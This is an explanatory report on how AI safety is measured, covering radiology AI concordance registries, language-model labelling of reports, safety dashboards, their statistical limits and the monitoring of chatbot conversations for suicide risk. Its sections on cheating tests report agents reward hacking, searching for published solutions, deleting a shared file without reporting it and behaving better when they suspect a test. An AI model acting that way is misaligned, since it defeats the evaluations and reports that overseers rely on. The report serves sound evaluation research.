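Shared misses are likely in practice because some scans are hard for anyone to read. The software and the radiologist may both miss a very small bleed, or one hidden by the streaks that metal causes on a CT image, and concordance is least informative about such cases.

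Concordance is better at revealing software errors that radiologists do not share. If an update made the software miss ten of the 45 reported bleeds, the registry would record ten new disagreements. Concordance would fall only from 100% to 99%, which staff could easily overlook, but the share of reported bleeds that the software flagged would fall from 100% to 78%. A hospital should therefore track that share as well, since the much larger number of clear scans hardly affects it.

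### When the radiologist has seen the AI result

Concordance is also too high if radiologists change their reports to match the AI. Researchers call this incorporation bias because the AI result being tested has become part of the standard used to judge it. It is common in studies of AI tools already in use. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans, and all 18 radiologists who wrote those reports had full access to the AI output.

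Another invented set of 1,000 scans, again with 50 bleeds, shows the size of the effect. The AI finds 42 of the bleeds and raises ten false alarms. Working without the AI, the radiologist finds 45 bleeds, 39 of which the AI also found, and raises no false alarms, so the two disagree on 19 scans.

If the radiologist sees the AI results first, the alerts help the radiologist find the three bleeds that only the AI had found, but also lead the radiologist to report two of the AI's false alarms as bleeds. The radiologist also overlooks two of the six bleeds that the AI had missed, because the absence of an alert is reassuring. The radiologist and the AI now disagree on 12 scans.

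| Measure of the AI | Radiologist reads alone | Radiologist sees the AI result | Judged by the true diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Share of flags that were right | 75% | 85% | 81% |
| Share of bleeds flagged | 87% | 92% | 84% |

The AI output did not change, but all of its apparent scores rose. One of the radiologist's changes helped three patients and the other two harmed four, but all three changes increased concordance. The registry's records cannot show which reports the AI influenced, but a hospital could estimate the effect by asking a second radiologist to read a random sample of scans without the AI output.

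The problem will get worse when AI writes the first draft of the report. ACR said in July 2026 that it was working on an automated way to assess report-drafting systems in Assess-AI, but did not describe the method. If the registry compared the draft with the final report, every error the radiologist failed to correct would count as agreement.

### Testing language models as readers of reports

The language model's mistakes can also distort concordance. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined this step in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, using 29,766 head scans taken at fourteen hospitals between July 2024 and April 2025. A bleed detector from Viz.ai had flagged 1,469 of them (4.9%), and the radiologists could see its results when they dictated their reports.

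The team gave nine language models the impression, which is the radiology report's concluding summary, and asked each model whether the impression described an acute bleed inside the skull. Eight were open models that the team ran on its own systems, and the ninth was a private version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team also created a consensus label, which required at least four of the eight open models to agree.

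Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the impressions to check the models' answers. They took every case in which the consensus and the bleed detector disagreed, plus a small sample of cases in which the consensus and the detector agreed. They set aside 236 impressions, or 14%, as too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. An impression containing only "no change", for example, does not show whether there was a bleed. The remaining 1,490 served as the standard for judging the models.

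GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the largest open model, had the best AUROC, 0.78. This measures how well a language model's reading of a report matched a radiologist's reading of the same words. It does not measure the bleed detector's accuracy, and nobody rechecked the scans to calculate it. With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of two percentages. Llama 3.3 recognised 85% of the impressions that described a bleed and 72% of those that did not, which average about 78%. The smallest model scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

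The models would probably score better on ordinary reports, because the team deliberately chose cases in which something had probably gone wrong. The published percentages imply that Llama 3.3 misread about 310 of the 1,490 impressions. If it read the rest of the full set correctly, it was wrong on only about 1% of that set. Rohren and colleagues randomly chose 200 of the scans their bleed detector had flagged. According to Flanders and colleagues, they found that the language model had missed a reported bleed only once. That sample contained no unflagged scans, so it could not show how well the model read reports of bleeds that the detector had missed.

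Even if the language model misreads only 1% of reports, that is ten per 1,000 scans, which could account for more than half of the hypothetical hospital's 16 disagreements. Staff might then spend much of their review time on the language model's mistakes instead of the bleed detector's.

The study also gives a real example of how concordance can make a detector look better than it is. The radiologists read 1,726 impressions, including every disagreement, so the bleed detector must have agreed with the consensus on at least 94% of the scans. But the Matthews correlation between the two was only 0.56, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

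### Whether combining models helped

Flanders and colleagues also compared the bleed detector with labels from four sources, using all 29,766 scans.

| Source of the labels | Matthews correlation with the bleed detector |
|---|---|
| All nine models, at least five agreeing | 0.571 |
| The three best models | 0.558 |
| The eight open models, at least four agreeing | 0.556 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.522 |

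The figure for GPT-4o was significantly lower than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than a single one.

Combining models may have improved the labels, but the study's evidence is indirect and inconclusive. The correlations measure how closely the labels matched the output of the bleed detector, which also makes mistakes. Random mistakes in the labels would lower the correlation, so a higher correlation may well mean better labels, but the team compared the groups of models only with GPT-4o, not with Llama 3.3 alone. Judged against the radiologists' readings, the eight-model consensus did not beat the best single models. However, this comparison was biased against the consensus, because the team had selected the cases in which the consensus disagreed with the bleed detector, and these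 would include most of the consensus's mistakes.

A vote also cannot correct a mistake that most of the models make. The team's instructions specified only "intracranial" bleeding, and the models often misclassified swelling and bruises on the scalp as bleeds inside the skull. Better instructions would probably help more than adding models.

For Assess-AI, the most important result may be that the same bleed detector, on the same scans, scored anywhere from 0.522 to 0.571 depending on who labelled the reports. If the College switched to a different language model, hospitals' AI tools across the country could appear to improve or deteriorate overnight. The College says it tests its instructions and monitors the models' performance, but its FAQs give no error rates. It could guard against these false changes by recording which model and instructions produced each label, and by testing every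 change on a fixed set of reports that radiologists had already classified. It could also let the model answer "unclear", because its published example allows only "positive" or "negative", which forces a definite label onto an ambiguous report.

### What the 2026 practice parameter asks of hospitals

In May 2026 the College's council approved a practice parameter, or professional guideline, on AI in medical imaging, which the College wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under the text put to the council, ACR's *Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, each practice should set up a group that includes at least one imaging physician to oversee its AI tools. The group should keep minutes of its decisions, including any risks it has accepted and the conditions for withdrawing a tool. A physician who requests a tool should not take part in the decision to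 adopt it.

The practice should also keep an inventory of every AI tool in use. Each entry should include the tool's version, deployment date, intended use and patients, rules for sending scans to it, local test results and monitoring data.

Before full deployment, physicians should test the tool on local images of varying quality from a range of scanners. They should agree in advance on what performance is acceptable, and state the age groups of any children in the test. The hospital could then compare later concordance with its own baseline as well as the national average.

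After deployment, the practice should monitor accuracy, drift and the results for different groups of patients. It should also log when radiologists accept, reject or override the AI output, and either contribute to a registry such as Assess-AI or compare its results with one. Joining the registry would not cover all of this, because measuring accuracy requires confirmed diagnoses for at least some scans, and the log would contain information that the registry's records lack.

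The guideline asks practices to decide who has the authority to take a tool offline. It lists three situations, all involving children, in which they should consider specific stop rules: a significant fall in performance, repeated errors in which scans go to the wrong tool, and a persistently high rate of overrides. It gives no numerical thresholds. Local thresholds make sense, because a children's hospital will have far more cases than a general one, but a hospital that never sets them has no working stop rule.

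None of this is legally binding. The College describes its practice parameters as educational tools, and a physician may depart from them with good reason. ARCH-AI recognition relies on organisations attesting that they follow good practice. The College went further on 1 December 2026, when it announced an accreditation programme. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the programme will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and assess how they select, test and monitor their AI tools.

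Registries may also gain a role in regulation. ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* describes an AI company's petition to exempt some medical software from the FDA's usual clearance before sale. In return, companies would commit to monitoring their products in use, and the FDA could audit them. The College suggests that Assess-AI, which is independent of the vendors but charges hospitals for the service, could do this monitoring as a third party. But concordance would be a poor replacement for a test on scans with confirmed diagnoses, because such a test can count the bleeds that both the software and the radiologist miss.

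## Dashboards built from repeated tests of language models

A registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports cannot count errors that the AI and the radiologist both make. Testers can avoid this problem by writing the cases themselves and deciding in advance what counts as a failure. Several organisations now test language models this way and publish the scores on dashboards.

The tester writes a fixed set of scenarios, such as a conversation with someone who hints at suicide, or a coding task with a tempting shortcut. The tester runs each model through every scenario several times because its responses can vary. A person, a simple program or another language model marks each run as a pass or a failure. The dashboard shows the failure rate for each version of the model, and the tester repeats the procedure when the developer releases a new version.

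All the models get the same scenarios, so differences in case mix cannot explain differences between their scores. But testers choose scenarios that are likely to provoke failures, so a score of 4% does not mean that 4% of real conversations go wrong.

### How many runs separate 1% from 4%

Suppose model A fails in 1% of runs and model B in 4%. With 100 runs each, A would average one failure and B four, but B would have no more failures than A about one time in eight.

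| Runs of each model | Average failures (A and B) | Chance of a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 4 | 25% |
| 200 | 2 and 8 | About 50% |
| 420 | 4 and 17 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10 and 40 | 99% |

The figure of 420 comes from the standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

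Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 runs of each model.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4% whether the tester runs each scenario five times or 500 times. If 4% of all possible scenarios provoked cheating, more than a third of random sets of 25 would contain none of them, giving a score of 0%, and about a quarter would contain at least two, giving a score of 8% or more.

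If a test runs each of k scenarios m times, and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the results are as precise as km ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, running 25 scenarios 20 times each gives 500 runs but only the precision of about 48 independent ones. Repeating those 25 scenarios more times could never give the precision of more than 50 independent runs, so a tester who wanted the equivalent of 420 would need at least 210 scenarios. Comparing two models scenario by scenario removes some of this uncertainty, but the result still applies only to the scenarios tested.

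### Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan, a safety-testing startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

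A model's score is its average cheating rate over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has scored 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
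| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance cannot explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%, but the order of the leading models is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, which is too few to reliably distinguish 1% from 4%.

The scores also differ greatly between models from the same developer. A company that knows only that its supplier uses "Gemini" could be relying on a model that cheats in 8% of these runs or one that cheats in 63%. Rankings depend on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

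Readers also need to check what each percentage measures. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 1.4% for chemical-weapons safeguards is the chance that an attack succeeds on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made 15 of them would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found cheating, in all of its capability tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. The tasks and rules were different from those used to test GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results do not show that Astra is 18 times better.

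### A dashboard that lets users change the score

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but does not specify which tests to use. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* assembles 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and sorts them by the four main risks in the EU's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

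The team tested 18 models on each item in its published form, in four altered forms, and within a simulated workplace with invented documents and messages. One alteration paraphrases the request, and another asks the model to reconsider its answer. Higher scores mean safer responses. Analysts might average the results for the altered forms and the workplace scenario by default, but users can switch to a worst-case score, which counts only the lowest result for each item.

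Scoring models by their worst case instead of their average lowered every model's score, by between 15 and 37 points. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72, but Gemma's worst-case score was 50 and Llama's was 36. The averages don't show that Llama would be much easier to exploit for someone who keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies.

Part of the fall is due to chance, however. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time, however the request is worded. Over five attempts at each item, it would give at least one unsafe answer to 41% of the items, so its score would fall from 90 to 59. The score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell only from 90 to 73, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in certain items. Repeating the same wording five times would show how much of each model's fall comes from chance.

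Users can also choose how much a model's capability counts against it, since a more capable model may do more damage when it fails. With a safety score s, a capability score c and a chosen weight w, the combined score is:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a capable model has s = 88 and c = 60, while a weaker one has s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0, the capable model leads by 88 to 60. At w = 0.5, the weaker model leads by 69 to 59, although neither has changed its behaviour. The slider makes this choice visible, but a blended score is a poor measure for monitoring because it can fall when a model becomes more capable but no less safe.

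In a survey of 21 users, 20 agreed that they understood what the score represented, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it did not represent.

### What averages hid in two mental-health tests

In *MHDash*, Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise how much danger a person is in. Psychology experts labelled online posts for suicide risk. OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned the posts into 1,000 invented conversations, each with ten exchanges between a user and a supporter. The team used 150 of these to test eight models.

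| Model | Risk level correct | Severe cases found |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-HA, trained on these conversations | 68% | 0% |
| BERT-MT, trained on these conversations | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 100% |

The two most accurate models missed every severe case. Severe cases made up less than 5% of the conversations, so missing them all hardly affected overall accuracy. A model could reach about 57% accuracy by labelling every conversation as unrelated to suicide risk.

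The percentages imply that the test contained only eight severe cases. Even a model that found all eight could miss up to 31% of such cases in general, at the 95% bound. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was low, so it may also have labelled many other people as severe cases. The labels came from the original posts, so a conversation may lack the sign of danger that led an expert to label the post as severe. The team used software that measures similarity of meaning to filter out conversations that strayed too far from the posts, but the software could overlook one missing sentence about a plan.

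All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models perform. The scores also measure only how well a model classifies risk, and a model that recognises danger may still respond badly to it.

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) tested a grader called ASTRA, which also looks at the responses. ASTRA is a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 instructed to look for eight kinds of risk in conversations between a user and an AI therapist. Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 conversations and were told to make about half of the risks subtle. A clinician and a research assistant independently rated each conversation, and a third rater settled their disagreements on 49 of the 800 ratings.

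| What ASTRA looked for | Accuracy | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|
| User indicates thoughts of self-harm | 100% | 100% |
| AI responds badly to those thoughts | 94% | 74% |
| AI is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 91% | 68% |

The published figures imply that ASTRA caught 17 of the 23 bad responses to self-harm and missed six. Its accuracy was still 94% because it raised no false alarms in the other 77 conversations. ASTRA was therefore better at detecting distress in users than failures by the AI, which a safety dashboard has to report.

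Across all eight kinds of risk, ASTRA made at least one mistake in 22 of the 100 conversations. The human raters used the same written definitions as ASTRA, so their agreement with it shows that it applied those definitions much as people do, but not that the definitions cover every serious failure. Szoke states that the results do not show ASTRA is ready for real use.

### How a grader's mistakes change the score

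Suppose a grader catches 74% of failures, as ASTRA did for responses to self-harm, and also wrongly flags 2% of good responses. If model A's true failure rate is 1%, its measured rate will be 0.74 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.7%. Model B, with a true rate of 4%, will measure about 4.9%. Most of A's apparent failures are false alarms. A tester needs about 1,200 runs of each model to tell them apart, compared with 420 if the grader made no errors.

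Studies of cheating show how much the detection method can matter. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits related to Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs, a second study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The audits used different models and denominators, which explains some of the gap and means the figures are not estimates of the same rate. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs individually, which makes missed cases less likely. In its review of agent benchmarks, NIST used software to detect successful cheating and had people confirm each case. This removes false alarms, but NIST acknowledges that the software may have missed other cases.

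Testers usually respond to this objection by comparing the grader with people. In the systemic-risk study, chance-corrected agreement with human raters was 0.78 for one AI grader and 0.79 for the other, close to the 0.82 between two humans. The comparison used fewer than 100 responses, only five of which concerned loss of control. The graders were models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers with the highest safety scores, so a larger human check would help rule out favouritism. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI grader was highly effective at detecting cheating on programming tasks, but only in unambiguous cases.

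A tester can also design tasks so that nobody has to judge whether an agent took a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find one that nobody planted.

### Developers choose what to publish

Faisal notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers. OpenAI publishes its evaluations on a deployment-safety site, in documents called system cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the card for these models covers biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement, OpenAI's internal use of the models, and their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards). OpenAI can run such tests before release and with access that outsiders lack. But it chooses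 the tests, and readers can compare two of its models only where OpenAI ran the same test in the same way on both.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published capability and safety results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Of the model scores, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these details and the developers gave none. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

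Independent dashboards only partly solve the problem of conflicts of interest. Gray Swan says it publishes every result and pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. A tester without such ties could check the results by running a sample of the same scenarios, if Gray Swan shared them.

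### Tests that leak into training

Models learn from huge collections of text, which may include public benchmarks and their answers. A model could then handle the test items safely but fail to do so with similar requests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, though this makes them harder for outsiders to check. The developer may still be able to see the items when a tester sends them to a model on the developer's own servers. To keep its attacks varied, Gray Swan collects new ones through public contests. In a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant.

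The systemic-risk dashboard uses public test items but doesn't count answers to their published wording in the score. Across the 18 models, the altered forms lowered the average score by at most about three points. This suggests that memorised wording mattered little, although a model might still recognise a paraphrased item. The workplace scenarios had larger effects. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 72 to 52, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 86 to 91.

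Rewriting an item can also change what it tests. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm, but only four of eight paraphrased items about manipulation did.

Agents with internet access can look up answers during a test. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and some searched for published solutions. A dashboard that reported only the pass rate would have overstated their ability by more than 50%.

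### Models that suspect a test

Rao and colleagues noted that some models have detected that they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured cheating rate will be 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 1.4%. In real use, where it might suspect a test only 5% of the time, it would cheat in about 9.6% of tasks. More test runs would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9.6%.

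Testers could compare runs with and without signs that the model suspects a test. But if 96% of runs show such signs, a test of 500 runs would leave only about 20 without them. Even if the model never cheated in those 20, its true cheating rate in runs without signs of suspicion could be as high as 15%. The 20 runs might also involve unusually easy or ordinary tasks. And a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in any text the tester can read.

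More realistic scenarios are the obvious remedy, and the workplace scenarios in the systemic-risk study were partly designed to provide them. The study did not measure whether models recognised these scenarios as tests, so Claude Sonnet 5's higher score on them could reflect either greater caution in realistic settings or suspicion of being tested. Developers can also remove users' identities from real conversations and replay them through a new model, which gives it fewer signs of a test.

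### Changes after the test

A score applies to the model as it was on the day of the test. The systemic-risk paper warns that models, developers' safeguards and the interfaces through which customers use them can all change afterwards. A developer may change what runs behind a product name without announcing it, and the dashboard will still show the old score. Even when nothing has changed, results can be hard to match because sources use different names. Reuel and colleagues found the labels "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources and had to work out which results belonged together.

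Testers can reduce the problem by recording the exact model version, the settings and the date of the test. Szoke, for example, named the snapshot of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025. To detect unannounced changes, testers have to keep running the scenarios between releases. The CUSUM chart described earlier suits this task. If a model's usual failure rate is 1% and the chart is set to detect a rise to 4%, a threshold of 4 would detect the rise after about 150 runs on average, with a false alarm about every 6,000 runs. At 25 independent runs a day, the chart would detect the rise in about six days on average and give a false alarm about every eight months.

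Companies that build products on a model also change how it behaves by adding their own instructions. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but a warning increased cheating in four of the 22 models. A hospital or a mental-health service therefore cannot assume that a public score applies to its product. It would have to run the scenarios on the complete system, including its instructions and safeguards, and repeat them whenever any part of the system changes.

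## Monitoring of language models in real use

Scripted tests show how a model handles cases that a tester has written, but not how often such cases arise or how a finished product deals with them. To find that out, a company has to examine real conversations. Nobody can read millions of them, so companies turn them into safety figures in four steps:

1. **Screening.** Software checks every conversation and flags those that may show a particular risk.
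2. **Review.** People, or a slower and more careful model, examine the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms.
3. **Sampling.** Reviewers also read some of the conversations that the screen did not flag.
4. **Estimation.** An analyst combines the results to estimate how common the risk is and how often the screen or the chatbot failed.

Screening detects only the risks it is set up to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one point looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

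### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 500 of a million conversations show signs of suicidal intent, and that a screen catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 9,995 | 10,470 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 989,505 | 989,530 |

Only 4.5% of the flags, or about one in 22, are right, because conversations without risk far outnumber those with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point about medical tests for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

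At five minutes each, the flagged conversations would take reviewers about 870 hours. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A second model can reduce the load. If it kept 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, reviewers would have about 930 conversations to read, nearly half of them at risk. But the two stages together would miss about 70 at-risk conversations, compared with about 25 for the first stage alone.

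The raw number of flags is also a poor estimate of how common the risk is. Here it suggests a rate of 1.05%, which is 21 times too high. An analyst who knows the screen's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-flag rate)

This gives (1.047% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), or 0.05%, which is the correct rate. But if the screen wrongly flagged 0.98% of the other conversations and the analyst still assumed 1%, the estimate would fall to 0.029%. An error of 0.02 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate would make the estimate miss more than 40% of the at-risk conversations.

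### Finding what the screen missed

The 25 missed conversations are even harder to count. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would have only a 2.5% chance of including any of them. If reviewers found none, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be three in 1,000 unflagged conversations. That would be nearly 3,000 missed conversations, about six times the total number of at-risk conversations.

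Reviewers can search more efficiently for at-risk conversations that the screen missed by concentrating on those that scored just below its threshold. If they read one in ten of these and found two at-risk conversations, they would estimate that the whole group contained about 20. They could also run a second screen that works differently and review the conversations that only it flags. Either method takes less work than reviewing a huge random sample, but reviewers can't use either to count at-risk conversations that score as harmless on every screen.

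Reviewers cannot tell from a conversation what the person did next, even if they read it perfectly. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every 100 people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Past behaviour is the strongest predictor, but most AI systems have no access to a user's history. Reviewers' labels are therefore a surrogate ground truth, like the radiologists' reports in Assess-AI.

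### Three missed in 800

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used the second-screen method on real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for the company.

Ash has two safeguards. Its conversational model can direct users to a crisis line, and a separate classifier reads users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. The team sampled 20,000 sessions from users who had agreed to share their data and used another language model to assess each session four times. Two clinical psychologists then reviewed the sessions that this model had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled their disagreements.

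| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's flags needed | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 | |
| Sessions flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

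The published figure of 3 missed in 800, or 0.38%, comes from this study. The 800 were sessions that the judge had flagged, and many were false alarms. The psychologists reviewed 344 of them and confirmed a risk in only 80. They did not review the other 456, which the classifier had also caught. Even if all 456 were real cases, the total would be 536, and the miss rate would be 0.56%. If only half were real, it would be about 1%.

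The three misses all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user typed only the letters "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash gave no crisis resources, but the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away. The study counts that session as a failure, but it would count a session as a success if Ash gave a hotline number, even if the user ignored it. In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel notes that there is little evidence that showing people these numbers works.

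Nobody reviewed the 19,200 sessions that the judge did not flag, so Stamatis and colleagues call their result a lower bound. The judge probably missed some cases because its instructions count a user's explicit statement that they will not act as strong evidence against flagging, and Insel points out that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. The December figure of zero does not show improvement, because the stricter rule excluded sessions that the judge flagged only once or twice, and ambiguous cases like the "SH" message are the most likely to be excluded this way.

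The study shows the value of having two safeguards, the classifier and the conversational model itself. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the conversational model decoded them and gave crisis resources.

### Why the scripted tests gave higher figures

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash on published test sets and concluded that it failed far more often on them than in real use. In the tests, it gave harmful responses to 0.4% of prompts about self-harm and suicide, and to 10% when the tester added that the material was for a presentation. In real use, it failed to give crisis resources in 0.015% of all sessions.

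These figures have different denominators, because every test prompt concerned a risk and most real sessions did not. Among at-risk sessions, the real-use figure is at least 0.56%, which is no lower than 0.4%. The tests also ran the conversational model without the classifier. They counted harmful answers, while the study of real sessions counted missing crisis resources, so a session in which Ash gave both a hotline number and a harmful answer would have passed in that study.

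Another test figure, 11.27%, is the share of runs in which Ash directly answered one of 30 questions related to suicide, not a failure rate. More than half of those answers were to two questions asking for advice for someone with suicidal thoughts, where a direct answer may be the right response.

The real-use evidence is still useful because it covers the complete product and includes language that no tester had thought of. To compare it fairly with the tests, researchers would have to take real sessions with at-risk users and judge the content of Ash's replies by the rules used in the tests. To compare Ash with general-purpose chatbots in real use, they would need the same data from those chatbots.

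### OpenAI's estimates of users at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Insel applies the user figure of 0.15% to about 800 million weekly users and gets 1.2 million people a week.

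OpenAI outlines its method only briefly. Its staff wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, checked them with outside clinicians and used them to measure real traffic. The company gives no sample size, error rates or margin of error, and warns that the estimates may change materially. If the screen wrongly flagged even one in 2,000 of the users who were not at risk, and OpenAI did not correct for this, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. Any at-risk users the screen missed would add to the true number.

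OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. It did not publish the rates before and after the update, so the estimate doesn't show how common these responses still are. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Clinicians who rated responses in OpenAI's tests agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so the definition of an unsatisfactory response is also uncertain.

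OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39%. The document gives no new estimate of how many users are at risk. If OpenAI's screen also connected conversations this way, it would find more users at risk even if no more people were in distress.

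### Alerts that did not arrive

Outsiders can check whether monitoring misses warning signs by creating accounts, typing in those signs and seeing whether the company reacts. They can test ChatGPT's parental controls this way. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents may get a notification when the company's system and trained reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that no alerts arrived when researchers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents.

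According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. The results do not establish a general miss rate, because the activation delay alone could explain many of the failures. But if OpenAI is right about the delay, the alerts would not protect a teenager in crisis on the first day.

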